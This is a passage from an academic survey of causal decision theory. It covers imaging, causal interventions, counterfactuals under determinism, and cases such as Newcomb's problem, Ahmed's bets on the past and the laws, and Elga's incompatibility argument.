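The stipulation also leaves open what the nearest world is like when the past and the laws of nature together rule out the act. Lewis allowed a small miracle just before the choice, and others let the remote past differ. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) avoids both.

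### Imaging

Imaging turns judgements of similarity between worlds into a full set of probabilities. On Wolfgang Schwarz's account, Lewis's version moves the probability of every world where A is false to the closest world or worlds where A is true. Peter Gärdenfors generalised imaging to allow other ways of spreading a world's probability.

Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5, and has a credence of 0.7 in rain. It can image these credences on taking the $10:

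| World | Credence | After imaging on taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5, rain | 0.7 | 0 |
| Takes the $5, dry | 0.3 | 0 |
| Takes the $10, rain | 0 | 0.7 |
| Takes the $10, dry | 0 | 0.3 |

When the agent is certain to take the $5, conditioning on taking the $10 gives 0/0 for both rain and dry weather. Imaging gives probabilities of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather, because the closest world to a rainy one where the agent takes the $5 is a rainy one where it takes the $10. If the $10 note is across the street, the $5 note is indoors, and getting wet is as bad as losing $4, taking the $10 is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 and taking the $5 is worth 5. The agent should therefore take the $10 instead.

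Imaging and conditioning can also disagree when both are defined. Suppose the agent's credences are 0.6 for taking the $5 in the rain, 0.3 for taking the $5 in dry weather, and 0.1 for taking the $10 in dry weather. Taking the $10 is worth 10 in dry weather and 6 in the rain. Conditioning on taking the $10 makes dry weather certain, since the agent would cross the street for it only if it were dry, and so gives the act a value of 10. Imaging leaves the chance of rain at 0.6 and gives a value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. An agent deciding whether to cross before it has looked outside should use 7.6, because crossing the street does not affect the weather.

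In symbols, the probability of C after imaging on A is

P_A(C) = Σ P(w) · w_A(C), summed over the worlds w,

where w_A(C) is the share of w's probability that goes to worlds where C is true. The worlds that matter in this sum are the ones the agent thinks might be actual. It need not think that it might take the $10, but each world to which it gives positive credence must have somewhere to send its probability.

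Rabinowicz shows that imaging does not guarantee well-defined consequences for an act A of probability zero. Whether it provides them depends on how the imaging function is defined. Lewis's formula with dependency hypotheses is itself a kind of imaging. Its function moves the probability of each world w to other worlds in proportion to the agent's credences given A and the dependency hypothesis true at w. These credences are ratios, so the function is undefined at w if the conjunction of A and that hypothesis has probability zero. Sobel's function instead uses the chances, at w, of what would happen if A were performed. Rabinowicz points out that such chances often make sense even at a world where nobody performs A.

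Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, takes the function itself as one of the theory's basic ingredients. For each act A he has a function, would_A, that takes a world and returns the probabilities of the worlds that A would bring about there. With finitely many worlds one can write it as a square table of numbers, and the utility of A is then a product of three things:

U(A) = credences × would_A × desirabilities.

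Multiplying the first two together gives the imaged credences. Gallow prefers to start with the last two, which give the desirability of what A would bring about at each world. Taking the $10 would bring about something worth 6 at a rainy world and 10 at a dry one. Averaging these with the weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives 7.2 again, and shows that the agent uses only credences about the world as it is.

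Gallow illustrates the difference from EDT with a choice between two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always have the same contents. Each contains $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw Righty. The agent is certain that the prediction is right. EDT values Lefty at 100 and Righty at 10, so an evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. A friend who could see $100 in both boxes would think this a waste of money. CDT always gives the boxes equal value. If the agent is already certain that it will take Lefty, EDT leaves Righty's value undefined, but Gallow's formula still values Righty at 100, because it contains that much money.

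### Interventions

A causal model says which variables directly influence which others, usually by a graph with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. An intervention sets one variable from outside and disconnects it from its usual causes. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, represents this by adding a new cause of the act that, when active, overrides the usual ones. An intervention can therefore change only the act and its effects. For example, wet ground is normally evidence of rain, but someone who has just watered the garden learns nothing about the weather from it. Pearl compares this contrast between observing and intervening to the one between conditioning and imaging.

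For the notes, let r be the agent's reasoning, w the weather, a the note it takes and m what it ends up with. The reasoning determines the note, and the note and the weather together determine the result. The probability of a complete story is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(r, w, a, m) = P(r) · P(w) · P(a | r) · P(m | a, w)

If the agent is certain to take the $5, the zero is in P(a | r), because its reasoning never leads to the $10. Intervening to set a to $10 cuts the arrow from the reasoning to the note and deletes that factor:

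P(r, w, m | do($10)) = P(r) · P(w) · P(m | $10, w)

The note does not affect the weather, so the weather keeps its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the weather also influenced the agent's choice, the intervention would cut that arrow too. The arrows from the note and the weather to the result stay in place.

The factor P(m | $10, w) is the probability of result m given that the agent takes the $10 in weather w. If it has to be calculated as a ratio of the agent's credences, it is 0/0, like the ratios that caused the original problem. The model therefore needs a rule that determines the result even for combinations of act and weather that the agent is sure will never occur. One such rule gives the agent the value of the note it takes, minus 4 if it crosses the street in the rain. The intervention removes the zero from the account of how the act comes about, but it does not supply this rule.

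Cutting arrows is also more precise than holding the past fixed, as another of Gallow's cases shows. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other coal, and you may put a sticker on either. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Suppose your gift has the toy and you put the sticker on it. If we held the oracle's words fixed because they came before your choice, we would conclude that your sister's gift would have contained the toy if you had put the sticker on hers. But your choice helps to cause those words, through what the oracle foresees, and has no influence on what Santa put in the gifts. Gallow therefore supposes a choice that does not depend on its causal past and asks what else would change. The sticker would have been on the coal, and an oracle who told the truth would have said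 something different.

Interventions also help to locate the difficulty in Pruss's two wagers. Suppose perfect rationality is a trait that the agent has before it chooses and that influences its choice. Intervening to make the agent take the first wager doesn't change the trait, so that wager is worth 50 cents to a perfect agent, and the second, worth $1, is better. This case has the same structure as the commenter's coloured token. But if being perfectly rational consists partly in making the right choice, taking the wrong wager guarantees that the agent is imperfect but doesn't cause the imperfection. As with the visit to the zoo, there is then no causal arrow for an intervention to cut.

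The three methods need different information. Imaging by similarity needs an ordering of worlds, and a poor ordering gives poor results. For example, an agent that takes the $5 when it is raining stays indoors and dry. If the ordering gave staying dry more weight than keeping the weather the same, the closest world where the agent takes the $10 would be one without rain, and crossing the street would seem to stop the rain. An intervention needs a graph with correctly placed arrows and a rule for each effect. Gallow's function needs no ordering or graph, but its only formal condition is that A is true in every world it returns. This allows a function that sends every world to one where the $10 note bursts into flames.

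### Counterfactual and causal decision theory

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory is a rival to CDT and a better theory. According to Gallow, Hedden takes CDT's guiding idea to be that one should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but it takes effort and the window will break anyway. Everyone, including causal decision theorists, agrees that you should not throw, so Hedden concludes that CDT does not fit its own guiding idea.

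In *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, Gallow replies that "cause" has two senses here. Your throw would be the cause of this particular breakage, which matters for deciding who pays for the window. But whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks, and CDT has been about influence from the start. He finds counterfactuals in nearly all the early versions of the theory. Skyrms preferred to avoid them, but accepted a translation of his theory into counterfactual terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Hedden about the slogan that good options are those with good effects, and reports Gallow's view that the theory doesn't need to be renamed.

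In Hedden's next case, you are deciding whether to go for a walk before dinner. You care only about the walk and whether dinner ends with cake or jello, which the cook has already decided. Going for a walk does not cause itself, so Hedden suspects that CDT will ignore the pleasure of it. In Gallow's reply, a walk with cake is worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2 and staying in with jello 0, and cake and jello are equally likely. Lewis's formula gives the walk a value of ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying in a value of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The formula counts the pleasure of the walk because each outcome in the sum includes the act.

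Gallow seems right that this dispute is mostly about a name, but it tends to obscure a difference between the formulas. Hedden worries that a dependency hypothesis might specify which act the agent performs, which would make it inconsistent with the other acts. Gallow replies that Lewis's hypotheses say only how things depend on the act, so each is compatible with every option. But Lewis's formula needs positive credence, which compatibility doesn't guarantee. When Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and Stalnaker's agree under certain assumptions, he adopts the convention that any number divided by 0 is 0, to avoid repeated qualifications. If an agent is certain it will take the $5, this convention makes every term for the $10 in Lewis's formula 0, so the total is 0. Stalnaker's formula gives 10 if the desirability of the outcome is stipulated. The two formulas can therefore give different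 values for acts of probability zero, so one has to say which of them "causal decision theory" refers to.

### What happens when the agent supposes that it has acted

Andy Egan's best-known objection to CDT may bring back division by P(A). In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people murderous and spoils their aim, and she is fairly confident that she does not have it. According to CDT, she should shoot, because she thinks she would probably hit him. But if she shot, she would conclude that she probably has the lesion and so would probably miss. Egan thinks she should use the opinion she expects to have once she has acted, which is P(A □→ S | A), the probability of the counterfactual given the act.

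Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, draws attention to a result of Gibbard and Harper's that undermines this proposal. It uses two principles about counterfactuals. Modus ponens allows one to infer S from A and A □→ S. Conditional excluded middle says that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. Suppose that A and S are both true. A □→ not-S must then be false, since with A it would imply not-S, so A □→ S is true. Therefore, whenever A is true, S is true exactly when A □→ S is. The rest is substitution:

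P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) & A) / P(A) = P(S & A) / P(A) = P(S | A)

Egan's weights equal Jeffrey's, so a theory that uses them is EDT. It cannot give both of the verdicts Egan wanted, that Mary should not shoot and that an agent should take both of Newcomb's boxes. Rejecting conditional excluded middle does not help much, because a weaker principle is enough for the proof. Fusco also proves a similar result for Lewis's counterfactuals about chances.

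The result does not show that P(A □→ S) equals P(S | A) before the agent learns anything. That equation would be closer to one that Lewis discusses for indicative conditionals, such as "if it rained, the match was cancelled", in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (1986). He restricts his equation to cases where P(A) is positive, and argues that the truth conditions of indicatives cannot guarantee that it holds.

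Fusco's proof has the same restriction, because it divides by P(A). To see what happens without it, suppose Mary's credence that she would hit is 0.2 given that she shoots and 0.9 given that she does not. Her unconditional credence in the counterfactual is an average of the two:

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence that she would hit if she shot | The same, given that she shoots |
|---|---|---|
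| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.893 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0/0 |

In the last row, the weight in Gibbard and Harper's formula is still defined, but the weight in Egan's is not. Treating conditional probabilities as basic would restore both Egan's weight and the collapse. Given A, the agent is certain of A, so S and A □→ S must have the same probability, whether or not conditional probabilities are defined as ratios. Egan's adviser would then be free, as in EDT, to infer almost anything from an act that was certain not to happen.

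Fusco thinks a causal theorist can reply to Egan in two ways. The first is that the argument from future opinions makes the same appeal to evidence that causal theorists already reject in Newcomb's problem. The second, which Fusco favours, is that conditionalising may be the wrong way to learn a counterfactual about chances. Some statements should change one's beliefs in other ways. For example, someone who learns that it might rain should have a credence in rain above 0, but conditionalising can never raise a credence from 0.

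### What ties counterfactual beliefs to evidence

The table also shows how the evidence loses its hold. The same two principles that gave the collapse divide an agent's credence in a counterfactual into two parts:

P(A □→ S) = P(A & S) + P(not-A & (A □→ S))

The first part is about what will happen if the agent does A, which can be checked by observation. If the agent has a credence of 0.9 in taking the $10, and is certain that everyone who takes it ends up $10 richer, its credence in "if I took the $10, I would be $10 richer" must be at least 0.9. If its credence in taking the $10 is 0.01, the lower limit is 0.01. If its credence is zero, there is no lower limit above zero. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 can therefore also be certain that if it took the $10, it would end up with nothing. Stalnaker's formula then gives taking the $10 a value that is well defined but wrong, and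 lower than the value of taking the $5. The agent takes the $5 and sees nothing that contradicts its belief.

One way to restrain such beliefs is to connect counterfactuals with chances. Skyrms held that the probability of "if I did A, C would follow" should be the agent's expectation of the chance of C, given A and the factors outside the agent's influence. Leitgeb (2012) proposes, roughly, that a counterfactual is true when the chance of its consequent given its antecedent is close to 1. One of Hájek's (2014) objections is that this conditional chance is undefined for some counterfactuals. If conditional chances are ratios of unconditional chances, it is undefined for every counterfactual about an act that has zero chance of happening. Taking conditional chances as basic avoids this problem, but the agent still has to learn what they are.

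An agent that is certain not to perform an act can still learn the act's consequences from other cases, such as the people it has seen take $10 notes. The counterfactual approach uses this evidence more reliably than EDT does. An evidential agent may give up its belief about what the notes are worth to make sense of an act it was certain not to perform. A causal agent supposes the act without looking for an explanation, so it keeps that belief.

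That rule applies to the agent only if its case is relevantly like the others. If someone has attached an alarm to the note that goes off only when this agent picks it up, the agent cannot learn of it from the experience of a thousand other people, or from its own experience if it never touches the note. It could still find the alarm by examining the note and working out what the wires would do.

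## When the past and the laws already settle the act

We rely on the laws of nature to work out what the wires of an alarm would do. If those laws are deterministic and also govern the agent choosing between the notes, the laws and the state of the world long ago together entail which note it will take. Suppose they entail that it will take the $5. There are still possible worlds where it takes the $10, but in each of them either the past was different or one of the actual laws is false. Under CDT, the agent should hold fixed whatever its act does not influence. The act seems to influence neither the distant past nor the laws, but the agent cannot hold both fixed while supposing that it takes the $10.

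The problem remains even when the agent does not know which note it will take and so gives neither act probability zero. The contradiction appears when the agent combines an act with a full account of the past and the laws. CDT seems to require the agent to do this, while EDT does not.

### A broken law or a different past

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, chose to let the laws give way. He calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or not exactly alike through any stretch of time. In his example, President Nixon does not press a button that would launch nuclear missiles. Lewis compares several worlds where Nixon does press it:

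| What happens in the world | Exact match with the actual world | Violations of the actual laws |
|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | Until shortly before he presses it | One small violation |
| Nixon presses the button without any law being broken | At no time | None |
| Extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the signal vanishes before it reaches the rockets | Until shortly before he presses it | Two small violations |
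| Extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the signal, his fingerprints, his memories and every other trace vanish | Almost always | One small violation and one that is large and varied |

Most people think that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a war. Lewis therefore wants the closest world to be the one where a few extra neurons fire and a war follows. To get this result, he ranks the criteria for similarity by importance. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law comes first, then maximizing the region that exactly matches the actual world, then avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

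Lewis calls the extra firing of neurons a small miracle. It breaks the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens, since no world can break its own laws. For an agent that is going to take the $5, the closest world where it takes the $10 has the same history as ours until just before the choice, when a tiny event, such as a stray pulse in a nerve, makes it choose the $10 instead. This event resembles the cosmic rays discussed earlier, except that it does no damage. Lewis allows a short transition because otherwise the change would be too abrupt. If a match had been lying a foot from the box until the moment someone struck it, it would have had to cross that foot instantly.

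Small miracles suit causal theorists because they keep nearly all of the past fixed, but Lewis's ranking may not favor them. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga argues that the ranking does not make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. A causal theorist could still stipulate that the past stays fixed. But then an agent that is sure of a deterministic law, and sure that it will take the $5, has to accept that if it took the $10, the law would be false.

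Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds that if the agent had taken the $10, the laws would still have been true, and the world would have been very slightly different all the way back. He argues that the past and the laws can't both be held fixed. If both would have been the same had the agent taken the $10, then everything they entail would have been the same too, including the fact that it takes the $5. So if it had taken the $10, it would have taken the $5.

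Lewis had considered such worlds and objected that small differences tend to grow, so we would have no idea what the past would have been like. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories the later state of the world varies continuously with its earlier state. Two worlds that start out close enough will therefore stay as similar as one likes for any finite period. Continuity alone does not guarantee that one of these worlds ends with the agent taking the $10. But if one does, ordinary reasoning about the past still works. For instance, we can still say that if John had forgotten his breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months, because slightly moving a few particles ten thousand years ago would not change how many breakfasts he has eaten.

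Either answer gives the act well-defined consequences. The drawback is that a law or the exact state of the distant past, neither of which the agent can influence, would have been different if the agent had acted differently.

### An expectation conditional on a contradiction

Pruss argued in 2010 that determinism leaves one of the two values that CDT compares undefined. He imagines an observer, Fred, who has your interests at heart and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Let K be everything Fred knows, and let V be how well things go for you. Ideally, you would choose A over B exactly when Fred would be more pleased to hear that you had chosen A, which is when

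E[V | A & K] > E[V | B & K]

where E[V | A & K] is the expected value of V given A and K. You rarely know K, so in practice you estimate the difference between the two sides. But if determinism is true, K includes a past and laws that entail one of the acts and contradict the other. One of the expectations is therefore conditional on a contradiction, and you are trying to estimate a number that does not exist.

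The earlier ways of repairing the ratio formula do not help here. An agent that obeys the probability calculus cannot give a contradiction even a small positive probability. Popper's axioms allow conditioning on a contradiction, but every proposition is then certain.

Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, and that even someone who takes it seriously has a problem. CDT would then require agents to disbelieve in determinism, so if determinism were true, only people who were wrong about the basic structure of reality could choose rationally. Pruss finds this hard to believe and takes it as a reason to think determinism is false.

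That is a large conclusion to draw from an undefined expectation, and a causal theorist can resist it at an earlier step. Pruss sets miracles aside, but a theorist who accepts them can consistently say what would happen if the agent did B, because the answer describes a world where K is not quite true. Lewis's dependency hypotheses also need not contain everything Fred knows, so they can be compatible with both acts even if K is not. Pruss's argument does show that one cannot value every act by conditioning on all the facts it does not influence.

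### Solomon's predetermination problem

In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Toby Solomon develops the difficulty for an agent that merely thinks its choice might be predetermined. He writes the value of an act as

U(A) = Σ P(S || A) · V(A & S), summed over the states S,

where P(S || A) is the causal probability of S given A. If the act has no influence on S, this is just P(S). Newcomb's problem then has six states, depending on what the predictor foresaw and on whether the past and the laws entail one of the acts:

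| State | Take the opaque box alone | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined to take one, million there | $1,000,000 | contradiction |
| Predetermined to take one, box empty | $0 | contradiction |
| Predetermined to take both, million there | contradiction | $1,001,000 |
| Predetermined to take both, box empty | contradiction | $1,000 |
| Not predetermined, million there | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
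| Not predetermined, box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

The usual argument for taking both boxes is that the choice cannot affect the prediction, so the prediction has the same probability whichever act the agent supposes. The choice cannot affect the past or the laws either. So if the agent has a credence of 0.1 that it is predetermined to take both boxes, the two states where this is true should still have a total weight of 0.1 when the agent evaluates taking one box. But taking one box in those states is a contradiction, so its utility there is undefined, which leaves its expected utility undefined too. The same happens for taking both boxes if the agent thinks it might be predetermined to take one.

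One might object that nobody needs to divide the states so finely. With just two states, the million being there or not, every cell of the table has a value. Solomon replies that an act's value should not depend on how finely one divides the states, so if it is undefined on the fine division, it should also be undefined on the coarse one. Lewis chose dependency hypotheses partly to avoid an arbitrary division, but a causal theorist who relies on the coarse division must still explain why the agent may ignore facts that it takes seriously and cannot influence.

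The problem remains if the options are decisions instead of the movements that carry them out, because the past may also entail which decision the agent makes. It would also remain if some event on a distant star were undetermined, because it depends on whether this particular choice is predetermined.

Facts about the future cause no trouble by themselves. Suppose it is true that the agent will take both boxes, but nothing outside the agent's influence entails this. Taking one box would make this fact false, so its causal probability given that act is 0, and the contradictory pair adds nothing to the sum. The agent has no such influence over a fact that the past and the laws entail.

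Solomon describes three ways out, all with serious drawbacks. One is for the agent always to assume, when deciding, that its choice is not predetermined. This leaves only the last two rows of the table, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The agent can still believe in determinism, as long as it gives determinism no weight in its calculations. According to Solomon, Joyce explicitly takes this approach, and it is also a plausible reading of Pearl's interventions, which disconnect the act from whatever would normally settle it. The problem is that the agent decides against its own evidence. For example, someone who is 99 per cent sure that determinism is true should be glad to get a ticket that pays $100 if it is true, but if she gives determinism no weight when deciding, she will think the ticket worthless.

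Alternatively, the agent could give the contradictory pairs probability 0. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the probability that these pairs lose has to go somewhere, and the advice depends on where it goes. Suppose the agent is certain that its choice is predetermined, thinks both predictions equally likely, and thinks the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Its credences are:

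| | Million there | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined to take one | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Predetermined to take both | 0.005 | 0.495 |

When the agent supposes that it takes one box, the bottom row gets probability 0. One way to make up the missing half is to scale up the top row in proportion, to 0.99 and 0.01. When the agent supposes that it takes both, it scales up the bottom row in the same way. The values are then

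one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These are the values EDT would give. This method can recommend one box even if the agent is not certain that the choice is predetermined. If the two predictions are also equally likely when the choice is not predetermined, a credence in predetermination of about 0.2 per cent is enough.

Another way is to move the lost probability to a state with the same prediction. On supposing that it takes one box, the agent moves the 0.005 in the bottom row to the 0.495 above it, and the 0.495 to the 0.005 above it. The million then has a probability of 0.5 whichever act the agent supposes, and the values are

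one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

A causal theorist will prefer this method, although it holds the prediction fixed by letting the agent's past vary. When the agent supposes that it takes one box, the probability that it was predetermined to do so rises from 0.5 to 1, yet it can no more influence that fact than it can influence the prediction. Suppose there is no predictor, and the million goes to anyone whom the past and the laws predetermine to take one box. Taking both still adds $1,000 whatever the past was, so the usual argument for taking both applies. But under this method, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. An agent that excludes contradictions therefore has to give up the usual argument in at least some cases.

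The remaining option is to keep the positive probabilities and fill in the missing utilities. An agent that is predetermined to take both boxes, with the million there, would get $1,000,000 if it took only one, since a small miracle just before the choice would leave the money where it is. Every cell in the table then has a value, and taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. Solomon thinks this is the most obvious reading of Lewis's version of CDT. The added outcomes count towards the agent's decision even though it is certain they will not happen, because each conflicts with the state it is supposed to occur in. In Newcomb's problem this gives the answer that causal theorists want, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT, has described cases where such outcomes seem to make the agent choose badly.

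### Ahmed's bet on the past

In the case that Ahmed presents in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is nonetheless free to choose. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which is roughly that the state of the world in the distant past was such as to make her take Bet 2 now. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
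| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P is about the distant past, which Suzie cannot influence. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not make her take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance, so CDT recommends that she accept a certain loss when she could have a certain gain.

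The recommendation depends on two outcomes that Suzie knows will not happen: winning $10 on Bet 1 and losing $10 on Bet 2. Ahmed argues that a causal theorist cannot leave them out of the table. Before Suzie knows what she will do, she has some credence in P, and because her choice has no influence on P, she must have the same credence that P would be true if she took Bet 1. Dropping these outcomes would mean adopting the second of Solomon's solutions, which gives contradictory pairs probability 0, and giving up the causal argument.

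One could also say that Suzie's choice influences the distant past. Some philosophers hold that A causes B if the correlation between them persists when a free agent controls A directly, and the correlation between Suzie's bet and P would persist. But on this view, if determinism is true, every human act causes the events long ago that led to it, and Ahmed doubts that such a theory is about causation at all.

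The case does not depend on determinism. Suppose the laws make it 80 per cent likely that a past state Q matches Suzie's choice, where a match means that Q is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, and Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $2 whether Q is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But given the 80 per cent chance of a match, Bet 1 has an expected value of 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20, and Bet 2 has one of 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. No outcome in this version is contradictory, so the undefined utilities that concern Solomon cannot be what makes it awkward for CDT.

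The revised case begins to look like an ordinary Newcomb problem, and so does the original. Adding $10 to every payoff in the first table gives $20 and $9 for Bet 1, and $11 and $0 for Bet 2. Suzie then gets $11 more if P is true, whichever bet she takes, and $9 more if she takes Bet 1, whether or not P is true. These amounts correspond to the million and the thousand in Newcomb's problem. Because of this similarity, Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, doubts that the case counts against CDT. P amounts to a prediction that Suzie will take Bet 2. It would be good news if the past had contained this prediction, but she controls only whether she gets the extra $9. Schwarz has no strong intuition about the case but leans towards taking the extra money.

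Ahmed answers that people react differently to the two cases. Many thoughtful people would take both of Newcomb's boxes even if the predictor were infallible, whereas everyone he has asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, prefers Bet 2. He also points out that an infallible predictor is science fiction, while many sensible people believe in determinism.

Schwarz suspects that the wording explains the difference. If P is the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, then she can make P false by taking Bet 1, and CDT itself recommends Bet 2. In Ahmed's more exact version, P is the proposition that the past and the laws of the actual world together entail that she takes Bet 2. Schwarz thinks the word "actual" causes a similar confusion here. Nobody could lose a bet that everything is just as it actually is. But if you had bet against it, at least your bet would have been different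 from how it actually is, so you might seem to have won. The sentence "everything is just as it actually is" expresses a trivial truth when you consider the bet, but something that could easily be false when you consider what would have happened otherwise.

CDT's recommendation also depends on how the bets are settled. The obvious way to find out whether P is true is to watch what Suzie does. If the bets are settled that way, her payoff depends on her act, which she controls, so CDT again recommends Bet 2. Avoiding all of these problems requires P to be an explicit list of possible states of the world long ago, with the payoff depending on which of them was the real one. CDT may well recommend Bet 1 in that version, but most people have no practised intuitions about it.

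Ahmed has another argument that does not rely on the wording. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, Suzie can win the $10 on Bet 1 only in a world where a small miracle makes her take it. In worlds where the laws hold, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. Bet 1 therefore has the payoffs of a bet that someone will break the laws of nature in the next few minutes, and Suzie is certain that nobody will. A causal theorist can reply that the columns of this table depend on the act, as they did in the table drawn up by the student who saw no point in studying, because on Lewis's account the laws would have failed if Suzie had chosen differently. But this reply requires treating the truth of a law of nature as dependent on Suzie's choice.

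### Ahmed's bet on the laws

In 2013 Ahmed published a case in which that consequence directly causes the problem. In Elga's version, D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. The agent has strong evidence for D and must either raise her hand to affirm it or keep her hand down to deny it. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1, so it seems obvious that she should affirm D.

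Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, works through a bet of this kind using Lewis's counterfactuals. Suppose D is true and she is going to raise her hand. She is right to affirm D. If she had kept her hand down, there would have been a small miracle, so D would have been false and she would have been right to deny it. Now suppose D is true and she is going to keep her hand down. She wrongly denies D, but if she had raised her hand, a miracle would have made D false and she would have been wrong to affirm it. Whenever D is true, the two acts therefore pay the same. If D is false and would be false whatever she did, denying it is better. With a credence of 0.99 in D, divided evenly between the two acts, the calculation is:

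| What is actually the case | Credence | Value of affirming D | Value of denying D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will affirm it | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| D is true and she will deny it | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Denying D is better by 0.01, which is her credence that D is false. More evidence for D makes this advantage smaller but never reverses it. If a colleague asked why she had denied a theory she believes, she would have to say that it would have been false if she had affirmed it. Schwarz does not expect this answer to satisfy the colleague. He shares Ahmed's intuition about the case and regards the case as the real challenge to CDT.

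Dorr's counterfactuals give the right answer here. If D is true, it would still have been true had the agent acted differently, so affirming it is better whenever it is true. But Schwarz describes a similar problem for anyone who holds the laws fixed instead of the past. Let H be the proposition that the world was long ago in a state that, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand now. Suppose that raising her hand affirms H, not D as before, and that she has excellent evidence for H, perhaps because God has told her. If D and H are both true, she will raise her hand. If she had kept it down, the past would have been different, so H would have been false and she would have been right to deny it. By the same reasoning as before, she should deny H despite her evidence.

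### Elga's incompatibility argument

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of counterfactuals would let a causal theorist handle all of these cases. His argument covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, whether supposing works by conditionalising, by imaging or by some method not yet devised. He requires only that supposing an act produce an ordinary probability function on which the act has probability 1. Elga sets aside the complications that arise when P(A) is 0, but treating conditional probability as basic would not avoid his argument, because conditionalising on A would still produce a function of this kind.

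He compares the bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem about the past. The agent, her credences and her acts are the same in both, but in the Newcomb problem she gains a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T if she keeps her hand down:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

She cannot influence H, because it is about the past, and keeping her hand down is better by T in either column. The argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes is therefore also an argument for keeping her hand down, however large M is and however small T is.

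Write P_raise and P_down for her probabilities on supposing each act. The proof needs three steps:

1. P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H). If D is true and she raises her hand, the past and D must entail that she raises it, so H is true.
2. P_raise(H) ≤ P_down(H). If supposing that she raises her hand made H more probable, then for a large enough M raising it would be the better act in the Newcomb problem.
3. P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D). If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false, since H and D together entail that she raises it.

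It follows that P_raise(D) is no greater than P_down(not D). In the bet on the laws, P_raise(D) is the value of affirming D and P_down(not D) is the value of denying it. So any such theory that gives the causal answer in every Newcomb problem about the past cannot recommend affirming D, however strong the evidence for D.

Each of the two accounts of counterfactuals gets only one case right. Lewis's account holds H fixed, so the agent rightly keeps her hand down in the Newcomb problem, but in the other case she denies the laws she believes in. Dorr's account holds D fixed, so she rightly affirms the laws, but in the Newcomb problem she raises her hand and goes without T for the sake of a past she cannot influence.

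Elga also shows that an agent whose probability for a deterministic theory D is above 1/2 can't hold the probabilities of both D and H fixed when she supposes different acts. If both stayed fixed, P(D) could be no greater than P(H), because D implies H on the supposition that she raises her hand. It could also be no greater than P(not-H), because D implies not-H on the supposition that she keeps her hand down. P(H) and P(not-H) add up to 1, so P(D) could be at most 1/2.

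One must therefore give up the obvious answer to the bet on the laws, the causal answer to the Newcomb problem, or the practice of evaluating acts by supposing that they are performed. Elga, who is sympathetic to CDT, finds all three attractive and does not choose between them. Others have since proposed revisions to CDT. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), for example, Boris Kment evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts that the choice does not affect.

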